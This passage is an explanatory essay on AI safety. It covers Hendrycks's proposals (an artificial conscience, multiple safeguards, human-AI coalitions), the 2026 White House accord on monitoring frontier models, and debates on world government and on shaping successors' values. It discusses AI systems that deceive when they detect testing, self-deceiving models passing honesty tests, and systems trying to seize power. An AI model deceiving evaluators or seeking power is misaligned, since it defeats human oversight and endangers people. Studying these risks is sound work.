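Developers influence a system's goals through the behaviour they reward, and they often reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks gives the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. It rescued more and more children, until people realised it was pushing them in. To keep an AI system from taking any one value too far, he suggests having it simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. In his example, the utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with happier machines, which the Kantian delegates would never accept. The two groups could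 agree to keep humans and make them as happy as possible.

Rewards can't remove deception by a system that can tell when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could during official emissions tests. Hendrycks therefore wants constraints inside the system as well, such as an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions. He also wants tools for reading a model's plans. But selection could favour models that deceive themselves, because a model that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass a test of honesty.

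Hendrycks hopes for an institutional safeguard, a coalition of AI systems and people that could restrain any one system that tried to seize power. Like Millidge's coalitions, it would work only while no system was stronger than all the others together, and it could turn against people. Hendrycks also suggests making AI systems depend on people in order to spread, but he expects selection to favor systems that can do without people, since they would be more efficient.

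He also wants governments to regulate AI like aircraft, which they inspect before anyone may use them. For the next several decades, he would give AI systems no rights and avoid building any that can suffer. Rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread. This would delay the future of conscious machine minds that Bostrom would welcome, but a delay is easier to reverse than the creation of a population of minds with rights.

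Hendrycks accepts that each of these measures has weaknesses and recommends using many at once. If three safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous systems for unrelated reasons, only one dangerous system in a thousand would get past them all. Selection makes the safeguards less independent, because developers go on to copy the systems that get through. He therefore also calls on companies and countries to reduce the competition itself.

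### Attempts at coordination in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but if it slows down alone, it falls behind its rivals, as Bostrom's argument about countries predicts.

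Evaluators could still make an agreement on pace easier to enforce. Suppose each company left a deposit that it would lose if caught breaking the agreement, and a company could gain $10 billion by breaking it secretly. If evaluators had a 50% chance of noticing, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable, but a little over $11 billion would be enough if they had a 90% chance.

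On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists its four layers of control: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems, has an internal team check that this monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the process.

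The accord is one page long and voluntary. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single testing method. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

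In early December, the companies agreed with officials to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time. As of December 2026, there are no results from which to judge the accord.

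If the companies keep to this timetable, the accord could help them notice bad traits in their models, which Boudry's comparison with domestication requires. It does much less about competition between companies, so a careful company could still lose business to a careless one. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company develops new models or sets a penalty for failing an audit, and the accord doesn't cover developers who haven't signed.

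The accord could still make stronger coordination easier later. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and they accept in the text that governments may eventually turn these measures into law. An enforceable law would come closer to what Bostrom has in mind, because a company could lose money by neglecting its safeguards. But an American law would not end competition between countries.

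### Tyranny and stagnation

Control over selection could be worse than the competition it replaces. Even the limits Carlsmith favours on expansion-only agents frighten him. He compares a civilisation that suppresses every possible successor to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who ask for more control usually imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. It could be totalitarian, or it could be incompetent and block newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do.

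Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could last much longer than earlier dictatorships. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone else's. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government would "rot", as firms, legal systems and software tend to, because no competitors would expose its failures. Bostrom's singleton can protect friendship and play because it has no competitors, but that would also let its mistakes persist. A future under a tyrant also wouldn't count as evolutionary in Assadi's sense, because somebody would have chosen it.

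Assadi doubts that people can do much about the problem. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition may have little effect. Suppose a campaign for world government reduced the probability of an evolutionary future from 12.5% to 12%, but raised the probability of permanent tyranny by one percentage point. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the campaign would do more harm than good. He thinks promoting coordination between many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

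Bostrom accepts part of this. He writes that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and that even if we will eventually need a singleton, which policies to support now is a separate question.

### Whether to constrain successors' values

Hanson's more basic objection is that people who want to control the values of future AI systems are treating them as a hostile out-group, and that human descendants would also become very different from us without AI. As Carlsmith reconstructs his reasoning in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, human values have changed enormously, mostly because of competition, chance and new technology rather than careful thought. On this reasoning, we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us, so we shouldn't force ours on our successors.

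Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have ended up with their own values. If we accidentally created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. It makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood everything we know. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could convince him that he was wrong. If so, preventing later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

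Hanson can't easily use this defence of change, because he denies that reason caused most of it. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, following their example means accepting a future that would horrify us in the same way, and Carlsmith doesn't see why that would be good.

Carlsmith also rejects the comparison with brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. However, he notes that training an AI system today is more like altering an existing mind than choosing between two buttons, so the charge is more serious there.

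This reply justifies some influence over what successors want, but not permanently fixing today's opinions. Carlsmith wants to leave room for changes that we would accept after reflection. A law could in principle allow successors to change their minds for good reasons while preventing changes driven by competition. But whoever enforced it would have to tell the two kinds of change apart, and a mind that had lost interest in friendship because of competition might argue convincingly that it had good reasons for the change.

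In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith applies the same suspicion to people. A common argument is that even a small error in an AI system's values would be disastrous if the system had unlimited power, because it would pursue the wrong thing to an extreme. People's values also differ. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of happiness might each regard the other's perfect universe as nearly worthless. People live together now without identical values, partly because they share some norms and partly because nobody has enough power to impose a perfect universe on the rest.

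He concludes that the problem is partly about the balance of power, so agents with good values don't need to control everything, but they do need enough power to protect themselves. A balance among agents that want only staples or thumbtacks would leave nothing for people. One reader replied that adding powerful agents with different values isn't always bad for those already here. Each person has a smaller share of power in a world of eight billion people than in one of 800 million, but is probably not worse off. The reader added that this might not hold for AI systems that were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.
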